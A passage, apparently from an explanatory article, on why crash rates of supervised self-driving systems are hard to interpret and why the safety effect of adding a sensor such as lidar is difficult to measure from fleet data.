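| Who chooses when to use it | The company | The driver |

A crash rate for supervised driving measures the system and the driver together. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, a system that appears to crash once in a million miles would crash once in 10,000 without them. Drivers may also take over in the most difficult places, which makes the system's own record look better, or cause crashes by intervening badly. Waymo made a related point in August 2026 when it called the development of driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

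Even if two fleets differed only in their sensors, a difference in their crash rates would be hard to detect. Suppose missed objects cause a tenth of the injury crashes in a fleet with one channel, and a second channel prevents half of those crashes. The injury crash rate then falls by 5%. At Waymo's crash rate, each fleet would have to drive more than nine billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That would take about 45 years at Waymo's current pace.

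A manufacturer can learn more by replaying its own recordings with and without one sensor, because the roads, weather and traffic then stay the same. It still needs ground truth to find the objects that every sensor missed. It also has to retrain the network for each set of sensors, since removing lidar from a network that has learned to rely on it would exaggerate lidar's value.
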